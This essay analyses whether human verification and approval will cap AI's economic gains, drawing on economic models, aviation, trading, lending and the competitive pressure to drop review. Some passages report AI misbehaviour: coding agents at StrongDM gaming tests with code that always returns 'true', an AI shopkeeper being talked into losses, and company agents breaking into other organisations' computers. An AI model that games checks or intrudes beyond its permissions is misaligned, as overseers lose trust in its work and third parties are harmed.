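Catalini and colleagues conclude that the value the economy gains from AI stays "strictly capped by society's verification bandwidth". Their production function does not imply this. It combines human steering and checking with measurable work at an elasticity of exactly 1, the value at which the formula has no ceiling. Measurable work is

$$M = T + vG,$$

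where $T$ is human time spent on it, $G$ is the work that agents do and $v$ is the verifiable share. If $v$ stays at 35% while agents do a thousand times as much, the verified part of their work also grows a thousandfold, and output keeps rising.

In the model, the human time needed to verify a task does not depend on how many agents are working, so people who can verify 35% of the work of a thousand agents can also verify 35% of the work of a million without extra hours. The model leaves out the possibility that a manager can judge one agent but not a hundred at once, which is the main reason to expect human attention to cap growth.

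Adding the limit does produce a cap, but only because the model assigns no value to unverified work, even when agents do exactly what people want. If people can verify only a fixed amount of work, $vG$ stops growing, and any further work by agents has no value in the model.

The value of unverified work depends on how often it is wrong and what a mistake costs. Suppose a firm's agents do 10,000 jobs a week and get 90% of them right, while its reviewers can check 100 jobs a week and correct any mistakes. Each correct job is worth $100. If the firm releases only the checked jobs, it earns $10,000 a week. If it releases everything, its earnings depend on the cost of a mistake.

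| Cost of one mistake | Value of the 9,900 unchecked jobs | Value of everything released |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $792,000 | $802,000 |
| $900 | $0 | $10,000 |
| $2,000 | −$1,089,000 | −$1,079,000 |

If agents get 90% of jobs right and a correct job earns $100, unchecked work is worth nothing on average only when a mistake costs $900. The firm should hold back unchecked work only if mistakes cost more than that, and only then do reviewers cap its output. That choice depends on the error rate, and the break-even cost rises quickly as agents improve. At 99% accuracy, a mistake would have to cost more than $9,900 before the firm should hold work back.

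A firm may also release harmful work because most of the harm falls on other people. In Catalini and colleagues' model, some unverified work goes against what people want and drains resources that could otherwise go to consumption or investment. If agents match people's wishes 90% of the time and people verify 35% of the agents' work, the drain equals 6.5% of all the work agents do.

They warn that the economy could collapse if the drain grows faster than productivity. But they also assume the number of agents grows in proportion to capital, so the drain acts like machines wearing out faster and makes the economy poorer at every date. If the verifiable share stays above zero and knowledge keeps growing, output still grows without limit. In the worst case, the verifiable share falls to zero as people stop doing measurable work, and output collapses because nothing agents do counts toward output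 any more.

Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use AI to verify AI's work, which makes the verifiable share look larger. They assume that shared blind spots then make agents drift away from people's wishes much faster, but do not estimate how much faster. They call the model's predictions testable but do not test them against data. Their charts of experience and alignment over time use invented numbers to illustrate the mechanisms.

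The paper's suggested remedies correspond to the three ways of raising the limit. Practice adds capable people, and better monitoring tools let each of them check more. Stricter liability makes firms willing to spend more on checking, so more tasks become affordable to verify. None of these would help much if attention were permanently fixed, so the paper's advice suggests that society can raise the limit.

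### Restrepo's economy without a human bottleneck

In the long run of Restrepo's model, attention cannot cap growth, because computers can do everything that growth requires. Output becomes a simple sum of what computers and people produce:

$$Y = p\,(C + kH).$$

Here $C$ is the amount of computing power, $k$ is the computing power needed to do an hour of human work, $H$ is now all human work, and $p$ is the output per unit of computing power. An hour of human work is worth $pk$, the value of the computing power that could replace it.

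If computers produce 99 times as much as people, people produce 1% of output, and if computers produce 999 times as much, people produce 0.1%. People's share of income falls toward zero, but their wages do not have to. Catalini and colleagues note that in Restrepo's model, total wages end up at least as high as before artificial general intelligence.

Adding computing power raises output by the same amount however few people there are. Unlike in the formula with a ceiling, computers can add to $H$ itself. If a machine can do the approver's work, the supply of attention grows along with AI work, and multiplying both by 1,000 multiplies output by 1,000 even when $s$ is 0.25.

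Restrepo therefore differs from Catalini, Hui and Wu on whether approval by a machine can replace approval by a person. He assumes that it can by defining artificial general intelligence as AI that makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise him for defining it in economic terms, which makes the question precise. But if an approval is valuable partly because a person gave it, no machine could meet the definition, however good its judgment.

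Catalini and colleagues reply that "humans will indeed be missed", for two reasons that apply to different kinds of work. First, people can judge some things that machines can't, because nobody has turned those things into data. Catalini and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as each human judgment becomes an example for training AI, so it is a reason to expect a delay. Second, somebody has to answer for the result. Better AI does not remove that need, but the last section showed that a company or an insurer can answer for many decisions that nobody has reviewed.

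Even if some decisions always need a person, growth may not depend on them. In Fortune (2026), Restrepo raises the possibility that machines will never take over much of what people now do, because growth does not need that work. In the production function, this corresponds to $s$ above 1, where the rest of the economy can do without the work. At $s = 2$ and $a = 5\%$, an economy with no human attention would still produce about 90% as much as before, while at any $s$ below 1 it would produce nothing.

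The same rule requiring human approval would probably do little harm in some industries but could hold back the whole economy in others. An economy could probably grow for a long time with a fixed number of human judges by settling more disputes outside court. Growth would be much harder if every new power station, drug and bridge needed hours of a licensed person's time, because most other industries depend on energy, health and transport.

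### RAND's comparison of AI tools and AI agents

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for RAND, estimates how much growth the economy would give up if AI could only assist people. It compares a Tool World, in which AI helps people work and do research but never works by itself, with an Agent World, in which AI agents can replace people completely. In the Agent World, output is

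$$Y = K^{b}\left[A\,(L + \omega G)\right]^{1-b},$$

where $K$ is physical capital, $A$ is technology, $L$ is the number of human workers, $G$ is the number of agents and $b$ is capital's share of income. Each agent does the work of $\omega$ people, a number that Sytsma varies between 1 and 10. In the Tool World there are no independent agents, so the labour supply grows only as fast as the population.

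Agents also join the search for new ideas, which raise $A$. Sytsma assumes ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so steady progress requires ever more researchers. The number of agents depends on investment in computing hardware and on how many agents each unit of hardware can run. Investment is between 0.3% and 10% of GDP a year, and Sytsma varies the number of agents per unit a thousandfold. The price of computing falls by 15% a year until it reaches 1% of its 2025 level.

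Since nobody knows the right values, Sytsma simulated 2025 to 2045 repeatedly, drawing the values at random from these ranges each time (a Monte Carlo simulation). Annual growth was on average 3.8 percentage points higher in the Agent World than in the Tool World, with a median difference of 2.6 points. The Tool World grew faster in about 2% of the runs, because in those runs the agents were inefficient and there was too little hardware to run many of them.

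Sytsma puts the Agent World's GDP in 2045 at about 3.6 times the Tool World's, and elsewhere in the report at three times. The gap in a typical run is much smaller, because an extra 2.6 points of growth a year for 20 years makes an economy only about 1.7 times as large. The average is higher because the Agent World's economy becomes several orders of magnitude larger in a few runs, so the average depends heavily on how likely those runs are.

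Several assumptions favour the Agent World. Agents are perfect substitutes for people, so no task can become a weak link. Sytsma also assumes that developers have made agents safe and that the change causes no disruption or political resistance. Nobody has to check the agents' work, so the simulation can't show whether human approval would hold them back. Sytsma calls the Agent World's faster growth unsurprising, because the Tool World has a human bottleneck by definition. He presents the results as an upper bound on the gains.

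The simulation is more useful for estimating what a strict limit on AI would cost. Sytsma calculates that keeping AI as a tool until 2045 would be worthwhile only if it brought other benefits, such as safety, worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual GDP, depending on how much people dislike risk. Requiring people to approve important decisions would probably cost much less, because agents could still do the work and people would spend time only on approving it. In the Tool World, people do all the work themselves with AI's help, which would take far more of their hours than approving it if AI becomes as capable as Sytsma assumes.

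## Whether people will keep requiring human approval

Having a person approve important decisions takes time and money, so people will keep requiring it only as long as they have a reason to. They have three main reasons, and better AI affects each one differently.

| Why a person approves | Example | What would end the need |
|---|---|---|
| The person judges better than the AI | A senior engineer checks an agent's software design | AI that judges designs better |
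| A rule requires it | A doctor signs a renewal that the AI gets right as often as doctors do | A change in the rule |
| The decision counts only if a person makes it | A patient consents to an operation | Nothing that AI could learn to do |

People often require approval for more than one of these reasons. Legislators required an engineer's seal on bridge plans because nobody else could judge the plans as well. If AI becomes the better judge, that reason will no longer hold, but the rule will remain until legislators change it. That could take years, but the rule will last only as long as voters and legislators want it to.

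People may keep their advantage in judgment for longer than test results suggest. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). A tool for predicting sepsis, sold by the health software company Epic, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool had partly been repeating doctors' judgment, because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis.

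In Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Christian Catalini expects machines to match people's intuition about unfamiliar situations in less than a decade. He expects some areas to stay hard to measure, including frontier research, politics and deciding what is worth caring about. Research probably doesn't belong with the other two, because a discovery is equally true whoever makes it. People will lead research only while they are better at it than machines. A law, however, needs people to accept how it was made, and better machine judgment can't guarantee that.

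### Decisions that only a person can make

A surgeon who operates on a conscious adult without consent breaks the law, even if an AI system correctly predicted that the patient would agree. A correct prediction also can't replace a person's vote or an owner's choice of what a company is for.

Such decisions account for much of the economy's spending. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and people chose most of those purchases. But a buyer approves only the finished product, not the work behind it. Someone who buys a car makes one decision, no matter how many the carmaker's staff and AI agents made to produce it.

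These choices also take less attention than the amount of money involved might suggest. If 150 million Americans each spend ten hours on an election every two years, they use 750 million hours a year, or about a quarter of 1% of the hours Americans work. Shopping takes much longer, but the time depends on how many things people choose and hardly at all on their price. For example, a household whose income doubles can spend more on one car instead of choosing two.

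When the customer must give the approval, the supply of attention grows with demand. A hospital that performs ten times as many operations needs ten times as many consents, and it has ten times as many patients to give them. The staff time needed to explain each operation is scarcer, but AI could do much of the explaining.

People can also hand these decisions over. An investor who buys an index fund lets the fund's managers vote the shares, and a shopper can tell an agent to reorder whatever has run out. Asking people to decide too often may be worse than letting them delegate. Only the visitor can consent to tracking on a European website, but many visitors give the request almost no thought and click whichever button removes the banner fastest.

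Decisions that only a person can make are therefore unlikely to slow AI adoption much. If human approval holds back adoption for decades, it will mostly be because people still have better judgment than AI or because rules require their approval.

### Why competition may end the requirement

Kulveit and colleagues' argument that firms with strict human oversight will fall behind needs several steps to hold:

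1. Dropping review makes a firm cheaper or faster.
2. The savings exceed what the extra mistakes cost the firm.
3. Customers or investors move to the cheaper firm.
4. Rivals drop review too, or shrink.
5. Countries that forbid this fall behind countries that allow it.

Skipping human approval saves a larger share of the cost as AI improves. Suppose a job costs $95 to do and $5 to check, so skipping the check saves 5%. If AI cuts the cost of doing the job to $0.95 and the check still costs $5, the total falls to $5.95 and skipping the check saves 84%. A rival who skips it can then charge less than a sixth as much.

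Whether those savings exceed the cost of mistakes depends on how often the AI is wrong and what a mistake costs the firm, which may be much less than what it costs everyone else.

Other pressures make human reviewers more expensive relative to AI. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments tax and regulate human work much more heavily than AI. The researchers also expect people to stop training for work once AI seems likely to take it over, which would leave fewer people able to review AI's work.

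Catalini also thinks calls to limit AI to assisting people are unlikely to hold up against competitive pressure, Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*.

The steps about customers and rivals most need evidence, but neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Catalini names an industry in which firms that kept human review of AI's work lost business to firms that dropped it. The software company whose engineers doubled their output did cut human review, but its own technology chief ordered the cut, and the study of the company did not track its competitors.

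The argument also assumes that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual-disempowerment scenarios in general for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while AI still made expensive mistakes, many firms would find it profitable to keep paying reviewers.

### What could keep firms reviewing

Firms have an incentive to keep some control over AI because unreviewed mistakes cost them money. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that poorly controlled AI will be too error-prone to make business sense. They point to driverless cars, where the cautious Waymo leads, the more aggressive Cruise lost its permits, and Uber, which had a lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe safety explains much of the difference, but a few companies are too small a sample to establish that. Also, a regulator stopped Cruise before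 customers had much chance to react.

They also describe an industry where the market failed to do this. Social media companies arguably neglected the harm their recommendation systems might do, and competition made them rely on those systems more. Car crashes are easy to see, but researchers still disagree about which harms the recommendation systems caused. Mistakes in much office work are also harder to see than a car crash. For example, a person whom an AI system wrongly refuses a loan may never learn of the mistake.

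Customers and insurers can insist on review even when a firm would rather skip it. Newman and colleagues report that a person must review every proposed change under the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer project that maintains a free operating system, and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice. But a customer can rarely tell how much review a product received. Without an independent audit, a seller could stop reviewing without telling customers and keep charging for it.

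A law can remove the competitive disadvantage by binding all rivals at once. Narayanan and Kapoor list industries where companies once competed by neglecting safety, including meatpacking, mining and steamboats, until regulation made them bear the costs. Congress required inspections of steamboat boilers in 1838, but the boat owners paid the inspectors, and boilers kept exploding. A second law, in 1852, created a stronger federal inspection service and licensed engineers and pilots. Deaths from explosions fell in the years that followed.

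Kulveit and colleagues expect laws that require human oversight to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more a rule costs, the harder firms will try to get around it. The $5 check fits their argument, since skipping it would now save a firm 84% of the job's cost, up from 5%. But society can also afford the rule more easily, because the customer who used to pay $100 for the job now pays $5.95 with the check included.

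Owners could also require human approval in their own companies. AI doesn't take away their property, so in principle they can keep deciding how firms use their capital. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would preserve owners' power. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which started out strong but lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution. Owners who insist on approval might similarly keep their companies while less cautious owners grow richer. Most shareholders also want a return and have little reason to vote for reviews that reduce it.

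### Control without approving each decision

Narayanan and Kapoor say that requiring human approval of every decision removes much of the benefit of automation, so either the reviewer starts approving decisions without real scrutiny or a less safe rival wins. Kulveit and colleagues would agree, but the two groups disagree about what replaces that approval.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI systems by auditing and monitoring them, limiting what they can access, and making their actions reversible. Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 refunds a day and each takes five minutes to check. Checking them all would take 833 hours. Staff could instead check 100, which takes about eight hours, and have the system stop automatically if the day's refunds exceed a set amount. They would miss most mistakes, but they would know roughly how often mistakes occurred, and the limit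 would cap each day's loss. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of jobs will consist of this kind of oversight.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades, because organisations have to change before a new technology pays off. American factories gained little from electricity until owners redesigned them around production lines, nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that this prediction does not depend on AI progress slowing down. The limits are outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

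In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project disputes much of this, rejecting the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without first aligning its goals with theirs.

Software development so far supports the critics on speed. The company with the mandate to double output cut its human review substantially in less than two and a half years. Medicine looks closer to the slow adoption Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Doctors in Utah's prescription pilot were still checking every renewal seven months after its launch.

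### Flying, trading and lending

The history of airliner crews supports both sides. In the 1950s a cockpit could hold a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator, according to the Forbes BiH article *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost* ("Will single-pilot airliners become a reality"). Better equipment gradually replaced the radio operator and the navigator. Removing the flight engineer took a political fight, because American pilots' unions wanted a third crew member on new jets. In 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two pilots could fly them safely, and the two-pilot Boeing 767 entered service the next year.

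Regulators have so far refused to let airliners fly with one pilot instead of two. In 2017 Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency to examine single-pilot flights, and Airbus expected to have the technology ready in some aircraft by 2025. Research for the agency found in 2025 that current technology could not guarantee the same safety as two pilots. Pilots' unions also oppose the change. Airlines compete on price and would save money with one pilot, so this is good evidence that regulation can preserve a requirement for humans despite competition. However, the rule requires two pilots to be in the cockpit, and they don't approve each movement the autopilot makes.

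Until recently, American regulators were more permissive with some smaller business jets. Since 1984, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had granted exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation jets designed for two, according to aerokurier's *Single Pilot-Verbot für Cessna Citation-Modelle* (2026). On 28 September 2026 the agency announced that it would end them. The National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reports that, with one pilot, these jets had about twice the accident rate of similar Citations also flown by one pilot. This suggests that a jet designed for two pilots is a poor choice for one, but it doesn't show how much safer a second pilot would have made the flights.

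Securities trading gave up human approval much more completely. By 2010, computers were sending and matching most orders on American stock exchanges. On 6 May that year, share prices plunged by about 9% and largely recovered within the hour, and automated trading played a part. Regulators responded by introducing automatic halts for individual shares whose prices moved too far and requiring brokers to set automatic limits on orders before they reached the market. They did not bring back human approval of each order, but a broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

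The controls did not prevent every disaster. In August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital made about 4 million unintended trades in 45 minutes, too fast for a person to approve each one. The firm lost more than $440 million, survived only with emergency funding, and merged with a rival the following year. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them. The failure supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that poor control is bad for business. It also shows that monitoring works only if somebody acts on the warnings.

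Lenders moved to automated decisions over several decades. The American company Fair, Isaac sold its first credit scoring system in 1958, and in 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, introduced software that evaluated applications. *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* (Gates, Perry and Zorn, 2002) found that such software predicted defaults more accurately than human underwriters and led to more approvals, especially for applicants whom lenders had served poorly. Some of the researchers worked at Freddie Mac, which had an interest in the result.

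Better credit scoring didn't make the information behind the scores reliable. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many lenders approved mortgages without verifying applicants' claimed income, and many of the borrowers defaulted. Congress responded in 2010 by requiring lenders to establish that a borrower could repay. Software can do this checking, and American lenders are still allowed to let it make the decision. They must give rejected applicants the main reasons, whether a person or a program decided.

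Neither traders nor lenders went back to human approval of each decision, even after very costly failures. Most single trades and loans are too small to justify the cost of human review, and a lender can measure how well its system predicts defaults. In aviation, by contrast, a crash kills people, and a regulator licenses every airliner and pilot. Requirements for human involvement will probably last longest where AI makes decisions that are as dangerous and as easy to regulate as flying. The 37 years between the first credit scoring system and the mortgage software also fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow adoption, although today's lenders already have the computers and digital records that their predecessors lacked.

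### Firms that have already dropped review

StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems, started a team in July 2025 that lets AI agents write all of its code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), by the company's co-founder and technology chief, says the team's rules forbid people to write or review code. Willison (2026), an independent developer who saw a demonstration of the system, compares this approach to a "dark factory", where robots work without lights because they don't need to see.

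The team needed a substitute for review. Its agents soon found shortcuts, such as writing a program that always returns "true" to pass a narrow test. The team now writes scenarios that describe what users should be able to do, and often stores them where the agents can't rewrite them. An AI model helps judge how many of the results would satisfy a user. The team also built imitations of outside services such as Slack and Google Docs so it can run thousands of scenarios an hour.

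McCarthy publishes no fault rates, and his company has an interest in making the method look good. He recommends spending at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer, which comes to $250,000 over 250 working days, about as much as another well-paid engineer costs. His rules still leave people to decide what the software should do.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) warns that dropping human review inverts how society assigns responsibility for software, and that existing regulation is not prepared for this. Someone harmed by faulty code could not blame a careless reviewer, though the company could still be liable, as Air Canada was for its chatbot.

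Some AI companies have gone beyond code and let AI run small businesses. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, put a version of Claude in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people moved the goods. Anthropic reported in *Project Vend* that the shop lost money over about a month, partly because the AI sold metal cubes at a loss and let employees talk it into discounts.

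The shop mostly made money later that year, after Anthropic switched to newer models and gave it better tools and procedures. Anthropic had also added an AI manager to supervise the AI shopkeeper, but the manager approved far more requests for generous treatment than it refused. Written procedures, such as checking a product's cost before quoting a price, apparently helped more than approval by a second AI system.

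Anthropic's employees enjoyed tricking the AI shopkeeper, which made the experiment a hard test of its judgment, and models have improved since. But the experiment could not test whether competition forces firms to stop requiring human approval, because the shop had no real competitors and a bad decision cost little.

### Calls to slow down

In September 2026 several leaders of AI companies argued publicly for slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to let in outside evaluators and coordinate the pace of progress, and for international cooperation. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's Altman agreed and that Musk, who runs a competing company, wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry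 did not need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned that month and warned that AI could kill all humans, NDTV reported.

These calls concern how fast companies build AI and don't address who should approve its decisions. They are still relevant to the competition argument, because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead. The only step Anthropic committed to unilaterally was the outside evaluators, which OpenAI promised to match. Evaluators slow a company down much less than a limit on its pace would. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had weakened a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

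The competition argument predicts this. But both companies paused some work that summer after their own agents broke into other organisations' computers. Companies seem more willing to stop for a danger they have just seen in their own systems than to promise in advance to stop.

### Keeping a rule that firms gain by breaking

Firms will keep a costly rule if breaking it costs more than it saves. Let $g$ be what a firm saves each year by skipping review, $q$ the chance that an inspector catches it that year, and $F$ the penalty. A firm that cares only about money complies if

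$$qF > g.$$

A firm that skips a $5 check on a million decisions a year saves $5 million. To make this unprofitable on average, the penalty has to exceed $50 million if inspectors catch one offender in ten, or $10 million if they catch half.

Inspectors struggle to catch offenders because attention leaves little evidence. They can count the pilots in a cockpit, but a record that someone approved a case doesn't show that the person thought about it. Even violations of simple conditions can go unnoticed for a long time. The FAA began its in-depth review of the single-pilot exemptions in 2024, 40 years after it first granted them, and found incomplete records and improper pilot checks, some with falsified records. Of the 14 holders of one type of exemption, 13 lost their exemptions or did not get them extended because they had failed to respond to the agency or to meet the conditions.

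Regulators can make a human-approval rule easier to enforce by requiring things they can observe. They could cap the number of cases per reviewer, require firms to log how long each reviewer had a case open, and test reviewers with planted mistakes. Firms could still cheat, but it would take more effort than clicking "approve" without reviewing the case.

International agreement matters less if the damage from careless adoption stays in the country that allowed it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it mostly does, so governments have little reason to compete by lowering safety standards. They compare AI to nuclear power, which met strong opposition in many countries because people feared local accidents, rather than to nuclear weapons, which led to an arms race. Their argument leaves out military AI and cyberattacks, where one country's carelessness is most likely to hurt another.

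Kulveit and colleagues worry more that countries that drop human oversight may grow faster, until the most powerful economies are those whose people have the least control. This would happen slowly. A country growing one percentage point a year faster than its rival would take about 70 years to double in size relative to it, or about 27 years with the median gap of 2.6 points in Sytsma's comparison of AI tools and agents. Governments would have time to respond, but they would be under growing pressure to stop requiring human approval.

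A country can apply its approval rules to foreign firms without an international agreement if the firms' decisions affect its residents. The EU's privacy law already does this for firms abroad that offer services to people in the EU. This would not work for a foreign factory that used unreviewed AI work to design a cheaper washing machine, because regulators could not tell from the machine how many people checked its design.

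The agreements reached so far do not require human approval of any decision. On 29 September 2026 six technology companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit. A few days earlier, the United States had announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). The incident channel could still help. Governments introduced the steamboat inspections and the trading halts after disasters, and the channel might let one government learn from another's failures before it has its own.
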